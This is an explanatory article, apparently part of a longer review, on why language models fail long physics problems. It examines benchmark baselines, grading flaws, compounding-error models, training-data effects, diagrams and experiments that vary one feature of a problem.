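Besides ordinary accuracy, Qiu and colleagues use a score that gives partial credit for a nearly correct formula. A program represents each formula as a tree of symbols and counts the edits needed to turn the reference formula into the model's. An exact match earns 100 points. Otherwise the score starts at 60 and falls as the number of edits grows relative to the size of the reference formula. The answer with 2 in place of 4 earns 47 points, but zero under ordinary accuracy scoring.

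For the human baseline, 81 students from the same physics school, including 50 Chinese Physics Olympiad gold medalists, tried eight problems each. The students averaged 61.9% accuracy, and the top quarter scored at least 71.4%. The best model in early 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.9%, followed by o3 (high) at 34.8%, while GPT-4o scored 7.0%. Partial credit narrowed the gap between the students and Gemini from 25 points to 21.

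These students were far stronger than average, so a model that scores below their average might still beat most physics students. The baseline also rests on only 559 valid answer sheets for 500 problems, or about one student per problem. Qiu and colleagues also used these students' comments on unclear wording and on whether each solution was unique to help cut 757 candidate problems to 500. This removed faulty problems, but it may also have raised the human average by removing problems that confused the students. Reviewers had earlier reworded problems that models misread, which would have helped the models.

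The other expert baseline is much less well documented. *PHYSICS* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,297 problems from the qualifying exams that PhD students traditionally pass before starting research. Despite its name, it is separate from Zheng and colleagues' dataset. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 59.9%, DeepSeek-R1 44.3% and GPT-4o 36.7%. Feng and colleagues report that human experts, given enough time, typically scored 70% to 80% on ten problems each.

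The paper does not state how many experts took part, what qualifications they had or who marked their answers. It also calls the seven people who prepared the problems experts, though all were second- or third-year undergraduates. It is unclear whether any of them also took the test. The 70% to 80% expert score is therefore too vague to place a model among physicists. O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Skepticism vs. Convenience*, still repeated the comparison with o3-mini in September 2026 and cited the benchmark in a lesson for first-year physics students at Virginia Tech.

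### What changes along with difficulty

Models are generally less accurate on problems that require application than on those that require recall, and less accurate when solutions are long than when they are short. This does not prove that the extra steps cause the failures, because the problems also differ in other ways.

Some of the difference between recall and derivation problems in UGPhysics could be due to topic. In that benchmark, 23% of the atomic physics problems are labeled as recall, compared with 4% of those in classical mechanics. More than a third of all the recall problems are about atomic physics.

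The labels also depend on who or what assigns them. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o and do not report that people checked its choices. Zhang and colleagues sorted problems by the time students usually need and the theorems involved. They cite the larger number of theorems at harder levels as confirmation of those levels, but this increase partly results from how they sorted the problems. *PhyX* (2025) has six reasoning types, including "multi-formula" and "implicit condition", which do not correspond neatly to the four skills in UGPhysics.

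Some benchmarks use models' own failures to judge how difficult a problem is. *PhysUniBench* (2025) sorts undergraduate problems into five levels by how accurately models answered them. *ABench-Physics* (2025) takes most of its 400 fixed problems from graduate-level or Olympiad material that models had tended to answer at length and incorrectly. Low scores on such problems largely result from how the problems were selected and cannot show which skill the models lack.

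Models can also fail long problems by running out of tokens, and they then get the same mark as if they had made a physics mistake. Xu and colleagues limited most models to 4,096 tokens per answer and reasoning models to 8,192. Feng and colleagues found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B often reached a limit of 10,240 tokens before finishing their answers.

Marking also becomes harder, because a complicated formula can take many equivalent forms. On Zheng and colleagues' test, o3 scored 23.3% when a program applied fixed rules, and 58.9% when a language model rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected. On answers that people had already judged, fixed rules combined with GPT-4o were right only 58.6% of the time, compared with 95.9% for rules combined with a grader trained on physics answers. UGPhysics and the Feng benchmark both use rules followed by GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues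 found that their version agreed with people on 98 of 100 answers. Zheng and colleagues' test was probably harder, because they deliberately included many rewritten forms of the same answer.

Graders can also accept wrong answers. To allow for different units, the UGPhysics rules compare only the leading digits of a number and ignore the power of ten. ChatGPT's wavelength of 4 × 10⁻¹² m in the slit problem would have counted as correct, although the right answer is 4 × 10⁻⁷ m.

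### Faulty answers and newer scores

Some reference solutions are themselves wrong. One UGPhysics problem concerns a crystal with N normal positions for atoms and N′ gaps between them. Moving an atom into a gap takes energy w, and the task is to find the most probable number n of displaced atoms at temperature T. The answer from o1-mini was

n = √(NN′) e^(−w/2kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. This is the standard result when only a small fraction of the atoms move, although two slips in the model's working happened to cancel. The reference solution is e^(−w/kT), which is always less than one, while the problem states that n is much greater than one. Xu and colleagues present o1-mini's answer as an example of flawed reasoning. One such case does not reveal how common the fault is, but it does suggest caution about the model's 31% failure rate on recall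 questions.

Feng and colleagues' benchmark, *PHYSICS*, was first published in 2025 and fully revised in 2026. For the revision, Zhao, Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra solve every problem without seeing the reference solution, compare the results and correct errors. They removed 263 problems, including duplicates, and kept 1,034. Nearly a quarter of those (245) had needed a corrected reference answer.

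The revision also requires every answer to be correct in problems with several answers, where the original gave partial credit. Reasoning models can now write up to 65,536 tokens. The table compares the old scores with the new ones, which cover test problems without figures.

| Model | 2025 version (%) | 2026 revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 | 61.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 12.1 | 36.2 |
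| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 32.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.5 | 25.9 |

Scores rose sharply for the three reasoning models and fell slightly for the other two. Corrected answers alone should have helped both groups, so the extra space probably accounts for much of the rise. The 2025 scores seriously understated what these reasoning models could do.

GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4% on the revised problems without figures, and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.5%. The final check, which led to the removal of 75 problems with confirmed defects, may have favoured the leading models because it covered only answers to problems that all five of them got wrong. Even if all 75 had stayed in and counted as failures, GPT-6 Astra would have scored roughly 85%. The human experts' scores of 70% to 80% are not fairly comparable with these because they come from the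 uncorrected problems.

The revision sorts results by subject, so it cannot update the comparison between recall and application. GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 80.4% in optics, which had only 51 problems, to 94.1% in atomic physics. Zhao and colleagues analysed errors for a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 75.1%. It sometimes chose the wrong physical model or misread a figure, and a single misreading often led to wrong answers in several parts of a problem.

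## Why longer solutions fail more often

In early 2025, accuracy on PhysReason was 75% on problems with about three steps but 32% on problems with about sixteen, partly because errors accumulate. Researchers have also looked for causes in models' training text and in the limited computation behind each token.

### Compounding errors

Suppose a solution has n steps, each step is independently correct with probability p, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. The chance of a correct solution is then pⁿ.

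| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 15 steps | 30 steps | Length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 46% | 21% | about 14 steps |
| 98% | 90% | 74% | 55% | about 34 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 86% | 74% | about 69 steps |

A solver with 95% accuracy per step would do well on recall questions but fail a 15-step problem more often than not.

The PhysReason scores roughly follow this pattern. A score of 75% over 3.3 steps corresponds to about 92% per step, and at that rate 15.6 steps would give 26%, not far below the measured 32%. The comparison is loose because PhysReason gives partial credit and its harder problems also involve more theorems.

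Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. The length H at which the chance of success falls to s is

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Halving the error rate roughly doubles this length. A rise from 98% to 99% per step would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it would raise success on 30-step problems from 55% to 74%. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions in 2023 to reach a gloomier conclusion, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" refers to writing one token at a time.)

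### Checking and retrying

A solver that checks its work can do much better. If it corrects 80% of its errors, an accuracy of 95% per step rises to 99%, and the success rate on 15-step problems rises from 46% to 86%.

The 80% repair rate is an assumption, and a high one for older models. In the PhysReason study, models that received a faulty solution located the error only 33% to 38% of the time. A solver that repaired 35% of its errors would get 61% of 15-step problems right. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) also reports that models often missed the first wrong step in a solution. The solutions had a median of five steps, and 45% to 60% of the wrong guesses were one step away from that step, but a random wrong guess in a five-step solution would be that close about 40% of the time.

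Trying again also helps, within limits. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes one step at a time and a checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection the model retries that step, up to R times in total. If the checker rejects at most a share ρ of attempts, and at most a share α of the steps it accepts are wrong, the chance of completing N steps correctly is at least

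[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

Allowing more attempts per step reduces ρ^R, the chance of running out of tries, but does not change α, the share of accepted steps that are wrong. Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 100 steps, 12 attempts per step and a checker that rejects half of all attempts. If 2 in 10,000 accepted steps are wrong, the solution succeeds more than 95% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts in total on average. If 1 in 100 were wrong, the guaranteed success rate would drop to about 36%, and unlimited retries could not raise it above 37%.

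A long solution therefore needs a checker that catches nearly every error, but the usual checks in physics miss some kinds entirely. For example, checking units and magnitudes would not reveal the missing factor of two in the wrong answer to PHYBench's problem about three hanging balls.

Keeping correct steps also saves work. Suppose a problem has two parts, and a model has a 50% chance of solving each. Two complete attempts give a 44% chance that at least one gets both parts right. If the model could keep each part once it was correct, two attempts at each part would give a 56% chance of solving both.

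### Where the simple model breaks down

Some steps in a solution are more likely to go wrong than others. In the three-ball problem, the crucial step is noticing that the top ball accelerates, and the algebra afterwards is routine. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an estimate that only about 9% of the tokens in a text depend on distant context or general knowledge, and argues that most serious errors occur at those tokens. If a longer solution mainly adds routine lines, its chance of success will fall more slowly than pⁿ.

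One wrong choice of principle can ruin a solution even if every later line is correct. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same failure in agents, in which an early wrong assumption stays in the material the agent works from and the result is consistent but wrong. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes a similar problem on Olympiad questions, where a minor error in an early part misleads the model in all later parts. On the Olympiad-level problems of *PhysElite* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 made its first error at step 2.48 on average, and weaker models made theirs near step 1.4, which suggests that many solutions go wrong during the set-up.

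Errors at different steps are also not independent. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as addition and reversing a list. A formula with a constant, independent error rate did not fit the results well. They propose that small errors build up in the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold.

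Their formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c has two parameters: r, the level of noise, and q, roughly the number of plausible kinds of error. When q = 2 it reduces to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If accuracy is 50% at some length, this formula gives 94% at half that length and 16% at twice that length, compared with 71% and 25% for pⁿ. Under the formula, accuracy therefore stays high for a while and then falls steeply. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When Raju and Netrapalli told the model which method to use, the formula fitted again.

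The error rate can also rise as a solution proceeds. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that on tasks where a model must keep track of a changing state, the chance of error grew by about a tenth of a percentage point with each step. If the error rate started at 2%, that growth would cut success on 15 steps to about 65%, compared with 74% at a constant rate.

Recovery works in the opposite direction. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, include it in a formula for repeated steps. Let ε be the chance that a correct solution goes wrong at the next step, and c the chance that a wrong one returns to the correct path. The chance s_n of being right after n steps is then

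s_n = (1 − ε)s_(n−1) + c(1 − s_(n−1))

If a model makes an error at each step with probability ε and recovers from an earlier error with probability c, its chance of success approaches c/(c + ε) as the solution gets longer. Dziri and colleagues assumed that models recover only by luck, so c is tiny and success falls almost to zero. But if c and ε are both 5%, the chance of success is 60% after 15 steps and never drops below half.

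A final check can raise c a great deal. In the slit problem, a student who has settled on 500 nm can still find the mistake by testing that answer against the condition about the dark point. Models do not always do this. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that agents that chose one action at a time rarely recovered from an early wrong decision, while agents that first compared where their options led often did. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model" and says outcomes tend to be either fine or badly derailed.

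### What success rates by length can reveal

A falling success rate does not by itself show how the risk of failure changes within a solution, as a debate about AI agents illustrates. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured how well agents did on software and other technical tasks that took people from seconds to hours. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on 50% of one-day tasks would succeed on 25% of two-day tasks.

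If an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, as Ord hypothesized, the task length it manages 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it manages half the time. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports a ratio of a quarter to a sixth. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task continues.

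Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such data cannot establish this either, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks produces the same curve. Suppose that models get 99% of steps right on half of all problems and 90% on the other half. Average success is 63% at 10 steps and 34% at 40. A constant rate fitted to the 10-step result would predict only 15% at 40 steps. The risk of an error at each step is constant within every problem, but it seems to fall with length because the long problems that models solve are mostly the easier ones. A mixture like this could also explain why models scored above the predicted 26% on PhysReason's hard problems.

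Zhao then ran four experiments comparing the same task at two lengths, using two open reasoning models. In each experiment, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to search in the prompt. Accuracy per step can therefore depend on the length of the whole task, so pⁿ may overestimate accuracy on long problems if p was measured on short ones.

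### Frequency in the training text

Ohm's law appears thousands of times in textbooks and on websites, but a particular sequence of steps may never appear there. Fifty formulas can form more than 300 million sequences of five. Most of these make no sense as physics problems, but even a small fraction of them is far more than any collection of exercises covers.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that, because models learn by predicting text, they would be more accurate when the correct answer is itself a likely piece of text, even on tasks with a fixed procedure. One such task is decoding a simple cipher in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely series of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

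Training for reasoning weakened this effect but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which decoded 92% of the most likely answers and 47% of the least likely. They also varied how common the task was, for example by comparing a cipher that moves letters 13 places, which is common on the internet, with a rare one that moves them 12. Earlier models did much worse on rare versions of tasks. On the standard tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions, though it sometimes needed more tokens for the rare ones, and a gap reappeared when the answers were less likely. These models are now two or more years old, so the results are weak evidence of how strong the effect is in late 2026.

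Dziri and colleagues argued that GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 solved multi-step problems largely by matching pieces of them to pieces seen in training. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on numbers of the sizes in its training set but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included worked steps. The partial calculations in questions it answered correctly appeared more often in the training examples than those in questions it got wrong.

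They also traced errors through the working. Correct operations on wrong inputs usually produced more of the wrong values than fresh mistakes did. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from the training set, 82.3% of its correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. This suggests the model had partly memorised the answers.

Newer results count against the view that such models cannot combine steps. Raju and Netrapalli repeated the multiplication task and another of Dziri's tasks on the 2025 models, and found that accuracy fell with length as their noise formula predicted. They then told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. With this prompt, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. Labels should help a model that loses track of digits,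 but would do little for one that could not combine steps.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents from the models' training data. For each of 40 factual and 40 simple mathematical questions per model, they estimated how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of the model's response. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

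| Model | Factual questions with the answer in an influential document | Mathematical questions with the answer in an influential document |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion | 30% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, the influential documents often showed a method rather than the answer. On questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included the formula or code to calculate it for 16 of 20 with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. The same documents tended to influence answers to different questions of the same type. Answers to individual arithmetic steps appeared elsewhere in the sample but had little influence.

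This fits the gap between recall and application, since a model needs to have read a fact to recall it but can apply a method to numbers it has never seen. It could then combine steps in new ways, though it would probably still struggle with methods that few texts describe. The evidence covers only very easy mathematics problems, which the models got right at least 80% of the time. Ruis and colleagues also point out that they searched a small sample of the training data, and that rarer documents outside it may have mattered more.

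### Why written-out working helps

A language model computes each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. If it has to give the final answer immediately, every step that depends on an earlier one must fit into that single pass. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, cannot loop a result back through their layers, so they rely on rereading what they have written. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that written working adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. It also proves that working that grows in proportion to the problem's size lets a transformer solve sequential problems it otherwise could not.

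*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested whether written working helps networks solve four arithmetic problems. Three were inherently serial, meaning that doing parts at the same time cannot shorten them, and the networks solved these only with written working. The paper's proofs concern what happens as problems grow and do not predict the length at which a particular model will fail.

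Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of steps a model could complete at least 80% of the time on a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked for the sum of the numbers for selected words. Each step was one look-up and one addition. Without written working, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six steps. With written working, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

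If the steps were independent, 80% success over six steps would mean 96.3% accuracy per step, and 80% over 2,176 steps would mean 99.99%. Physics steps are harder than adding a two-digit number, so these rates do not apply directly to physics problems. But they suggest that when a model like GPT-5 fails a 15-step physics problem, it more likely got one difficult step wrong, such as choosing which physical principle to apply, than lost track of where it was in the solution.

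### What reinforcement learning changed

Sinha and colleagues also ran the task over many turns, with one word per turn, and found that models became less accurate after seeing their own mistakes. To test this, they changed a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The larger the share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though they counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to a wrong total. The effect was just as strong in larger models.

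Qwen3 models that had learned by reinforcement learning to write out their thinking were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that the training rewards correct answers over plausible continuations. Another is that these models worked out each turn afresh and did not refer back to earlier answers. This would only partly solve the problem in a physics solution, because the next step often needs the previous result.

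Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers can also teach models to combine steps. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems that chained two questions together, then tested them on chains of three. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 69%, compared with 40% after similar training without chained problems. The gains for three larger models ranged from 10 to 27 points.

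Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found similar transfer on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target (*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*). Models learned to handle more numbers than they had seen in training and used calculation structures they had not practised. They mastered calculations that split into balanced halves before they mastered long chains, and some lopsided structures remained difficult.

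Rewarding a model for correct final answers does not always teach it to combine steps well. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove that this training is efficient when correct intermediate steps clearly raise the chance of a correct result. Without that advantage, which can depend on how good the model was before training, the model can settle on a poor way of combining steps. The newest systems still make mistakes in linked steps. In October 2026, for example, the GLM 5.3 agent carried a sign error through a set of problems.

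### Why students lose marks too

Errors compound for students as well, so a student who gets 95% of steps right will also fail most 15-step problems. But students and models make errors for partly different reasons. People can keep only a few new items in mind at once, so a student who works without paper soon loses intermediate results. A model can reread every earlier line but has difficulty picking out the relevant parts of a long text.

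Experts reduce the load on memory by recognising familiar patterns. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) compares this with chess, where strong players remember whole configurations of pieces. The researchers asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without actually solving them.

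Both groups made about the same number of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, but sorted the problems differently. The undergraduates mostly used surface features, such as blocks on inclined planes or rotating objects. The PhD students grouped problems that looked quite different but relied on the same principle, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law. They also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30.

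In a second test, Chi and colleagues wrote problems whose appearance did not match the principle needed to solve them. One undergraduate put two problems under conservation of energy because their wording was about energy, although both required conservation of momentum. A student who starts from the wrong principle will get the problem wrong even if the algebra is careful.

The first study had only 16 participants, and the published sorts from the second are individual examples. In *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, Wolf (2012) credits the work with firmly establishing the contrast between surface features and deep structure. But Mason and Singh gave similar tasks to three large introductory classes and reported findings that differed from the original in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*. Their related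 article, *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, treats sorting by principle as only one of several indirect signs of expertise.

A model could make the same wrong choice as the undergraduate for a different reason, if problems worded in terms of energy are usually solved with energy methods in its training text. The final answer alone would not show which reason applied.

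Ord suggests that people may also correct earlier errors more often than agents do. In METR's data, human testers succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. But he notes that the figures combine testers of different ability, which would produce the same slow decline even if none of them corrected any errors.

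## Experiments that change one feature of a problem

Long problems are usually harder in several ways at once, so readers can rarely tell from a benchmark score which difficulty caused a model's errors. Some researchers have tried to keep the physics the same and change a single feature, such as the data in the question, a diagram, the numbers, or the help a model receives. Few of these experiments change only one thing, but they narrow down the possible causes better than overall scores do.

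### Missing information

Most textbook problems include every quantity the solver needs, while engineers often have to find or estimate some of them. Wang, Burkholder and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Potential and Pitfalls of ChatGPT in Science and Engineering Problem-Solving*, compared the two situations using 40 homework problems from a college engineering physics course. In one fully specified problem, the solver must calculate how strong a rope has to be to pull a 500-pound log up a 30-degree hill, given the coefficient of friction. An under-specified problem, which includes no numbers, is to work out how strong a wall mount must be to stop a dresser from tipping over when a child pulls on the drawers.

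Between May and August 2023, researchers gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4, 16 fully specified problems and 24 under-specified ones. If it replied that data were missing, they told it to make reasonable assumptions. It solved 10 of the fully specified problems (62.5%) but only 2 of the under-specified ones (8.3%).

Missing data cannot account for the whole gap. Wang and colleagues traced 14 of the 28 failures to a wrong picture of the physical situation, 8 to poor assumptions about missing data, and 6 to calculation errors, 4 of them on fully specified problems. Poor assumptions therefore caused at most 8 of the 22 failures on under-specified problems, and a wrong physical picture caused at least 12. One problem asks how much force each of 950 piles must provide to hold up a San Francisco tower that stands on a thick concrete slab. ChatGPT divided the weight of the building by 950 and left out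 the slab and the piles, so giving it the missing quantity, the density of concrete, would not have helped much.

The under-specified problems were probably harder to set up, regardless of what data they included. A fairer test would pose each problem twice, with and without the data.

Some of the bad assumptions did matter. In one question, a sea duck floats with about 20% of its body under salt water, and the task is to find how thick a layer of spilled oil would drown it. ChatGPT assumed densities of 950 kg/m³ for the duck and 850 kg/m³ for the oil, so the duck would sink in the oil. But a duck that floats with 20% of its body submerged is only about a fifth as dense as seawater, or roughly 205 kg/m³, so buoyancy would keep it afloat on oil of any depth.

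Wang and colleagues note that novice students also struggle to estimate real-world quantities, but report no student scores on these problems. They add that ChatGPT consistently identified the relevant physics concepts, which students often find hard to do.

Repeats of this physics comparison on newer models are hard to find. The 8.3% describes GPT-4 in 2023 and may be far too low for the models of late 2026. Tests outside physics suggest that missing information still causes errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on factual questions, both in full and with the thing each question referred to removed. The share of correct answers fell from 59.9% to 31.8%. Much of this drop was harmless, because the models asked for clarification on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. But when they answered, their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

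Reasoning models can also detect that information is missing and still answer, according to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026). Training them to determine whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it substantially reduced this behavior.

Estimating a missing value and noticing that a question makes no sense are different skills. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) tested five models on school mathematics. They solved most problems that depended on real-world considerations, but often calculated answers to nonsensical problems that appeared complete. The paper concludes that models probably still do better than students on such problems, while making the same kinds of errors. On a selection of ordinary problems from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, students averaged 41%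 and OpenAI's o3 got everything right.

### Diagrams

Scores on text-only problems provide a baseline for measuring the effect of pictures. Bralin and Rebello (2025), in *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini 408 text-only problems from the first volume of *Fundamentals of Physics*, a popular university textbook. The model tried each problem five times, and a person compared the answers with the book's key. The model got 384 problems (94%) right on all five attempts.

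In eight of the 20 chapters, o3-mini solved every problem. Its lowest score was 76%, on the second of two chapters about waves, and it scored 87% on the first. Bralin and Rebello attribute these results to the more detailed calculations that waves require. Over the last three chapters, on heat, gases and entropy, its score fell from 96% to 92% to 88%. Bralin and Rebello suggest that each of these topics is more complex than the one before, or that the internet has less text about them than about mechanics.

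Some failures came from overlooking a possibility. In one problem, a particle moves anticlockwise around a circle at constant speed. Its acceleration is 6**i** + 4**j** m/s² at 2 seconds and 4**i** − 6**j** m/s² at 5 seconds, less than one full turn later, where **i** and **j** are the horizontal and vertical directions. The two accelerations are at right angles, so the particle has made either a quarter or three-quarters of a turn. Going anticlockwise from the first direction to the second takes three-quarters of a turn, which gives a radius of 2.9 m. The model's solution covered only the quarter turn, which makes the radius nine times too large.

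Another failure was arguably the book's fault. A problem about expanding air gives one pressure as a gauge pressure, meaning the amount above atmospheric pressure, but doesn't specify whether the second is also a gauge pressure. The model o3-mini treated the second as the actual pressure four times, getting the book's answer of 5.6 kJ, and as a gauge pressure once, getting 1.8 J.

In July 2026 the same researchers published results for OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from April 2025 that can also read images. Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, used 1,203 problems from both volumes of the textbook, again with five attempts each. GPT-5 graded the answers, and people agreed with 586 of the 600 grades they checked. Average accuracy was 90% overall, 96% on text-only problems, and 79% on problems that combined text with an image. The gap varied widely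 between chapters, as these examples show:

| Chapter | Text only (%) | Text and image (%) | Problems with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves I | 93 | 17 | 7 |
| Motion along a straight line | 100 | 46 | 10 |
| Equilibrium and elasticity | 93 | 59 | 18 |
| Circuits | 100 | 88 | 20 |
| Gravitation | 99 | 100 | 8 |

The problems with images are not the same as the text-only ones, so the 17-point gap might partly reflect harder physics. But in the chapter on straight-line motion, o4-mini solved every text-only problem on every attempt and fewer than half of the problems with images. That chapter covers some of the simplest physics in the book, which suggests that reading the images was the main obstacle there.

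Accuracy also fell with difficulty, from 94% on problems the textbook labels easy to 88% on medium ones and 84% on hard ones. In their conclusion, Bralin and Rebello describe these as drops of 0.51 and 0.27 in the probability of a correct answer. Those figures are relative drops in the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, while the probability fell by about 6 and then 4 percentage points. They did not report accuracy by difficulty separately for problems with and without images, so images could account for part of this decline.

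Later models read physics diagrams much better. Donaldson and colleagues tested four models on 15 diagram questions from University College London. ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored at least 93% in every subject, while two weaker models, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 81% to 87% and 82% to 95% respectively. In one question, a diagram showed a horizontal force on an object on a slope. The two weaker models sometimes treated the force as parallel to the slope, as it is in many textbook problems, which made the rest of their working wrong. The two newer models lost hardly any marks in mechanics.

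The set also included a redrawn version of the circuit on which the earliest models had scored 12% to 15%. Gemini 3.0 Pro got full marks on it, while ChatGPT-5.1 still made small mistakes about how the parts were connected.

Kortemeyer (2025), in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, found a similar pattern with GPT-5 Thinking. It answered 24 of 26 questions correctly on a standard test of motion graphs, and 27 of 30 and 25 of 30 on two of his own final exams. Most of its mistakes involved circuit diagrams or tracing light rays with a ruler. When he had it sort the exam questions, it grouped them by solution method rather than appearance, much as the PhD students did in Chi and colleagues' experiment.

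The best way to isolate the effect of an image is to give models the same problem twice, once with the image and once with a written description of it. *ChemArgus* (2026) did this for chemistry, using descriptions written by people. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 scored 6.5 to 7.7 points lower with the image, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and MiniMax M3 scored 0.4 to 2.0 points higher. Some leading models of late 2026 therefore still lose marks when a problem includes an image, though fewer than the gap for o4-mini suggests. Chemical figures may be easier or harder to read than circuits and graphs, so the size of the effect could differ in physics.

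The exam tests at Durham and on the AP papers excluded drawing, which is a separate skill. In *OmniPhys* (2026), image generators edited physics diagrams and three physics graduate students graded the results. On a diagram of a convex lens, some generators misplaced or misused the focus, and others, including Gemini 3 Pro Image, added lines that did not belong.

### Changed numbers and changed laws

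A model that has memorised a solution should do worse when someone changes the numbers in the problem. *ABench-Physics* tested this in July 2025 by using a program to create three variants of each of 100 problems with different numbers. Across 15 models, scores were an average of 22.5 percentage points lower on the variants than on the originals. OpenAI's o3 fell from 79% to 51%, DeepSeek-R1 from 77% to 55%, and GPT-4o from 59% to 39%. The paper treats the drop as a sign that models rely on superficial patterns.

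The scoring rule could produce a drop of this size without any memorisation. A model got credit for the original after one correct answer, but for the variants only if it answered all of them correctly. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of solving any version of a problem, and each attempt is independent. It would score 75% on the originals and 0.75³, or 42%, on the variants. If it instead solved every version of three-quarters of the problems and no version of the rest, it would score 75% on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% on the originals and 53% on the variants, which falls between these two cases. The paper does not report average accuracy on single variants, which would be needed to detect memorisation.

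Even a drop in average accuracy can have other causes. New numbers may make the arithmetic harder, and they can change the problem itself, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out for mathematics. If a program raised the shortest wavelength allowed in the slit problem from 380 to 420 nm, no wavelength would satisfy all the conditions.

*SymPyBench* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2026) pairs every physics problem with a program that calculates the correct answer for any chosen numbers, so changing the numbers doesn't make the answer key outdated. It also scores a model's consistency across versions of the same problem separately from its accuracy, which helps distinguish a model that never solves a problem from one that solves only some versions.

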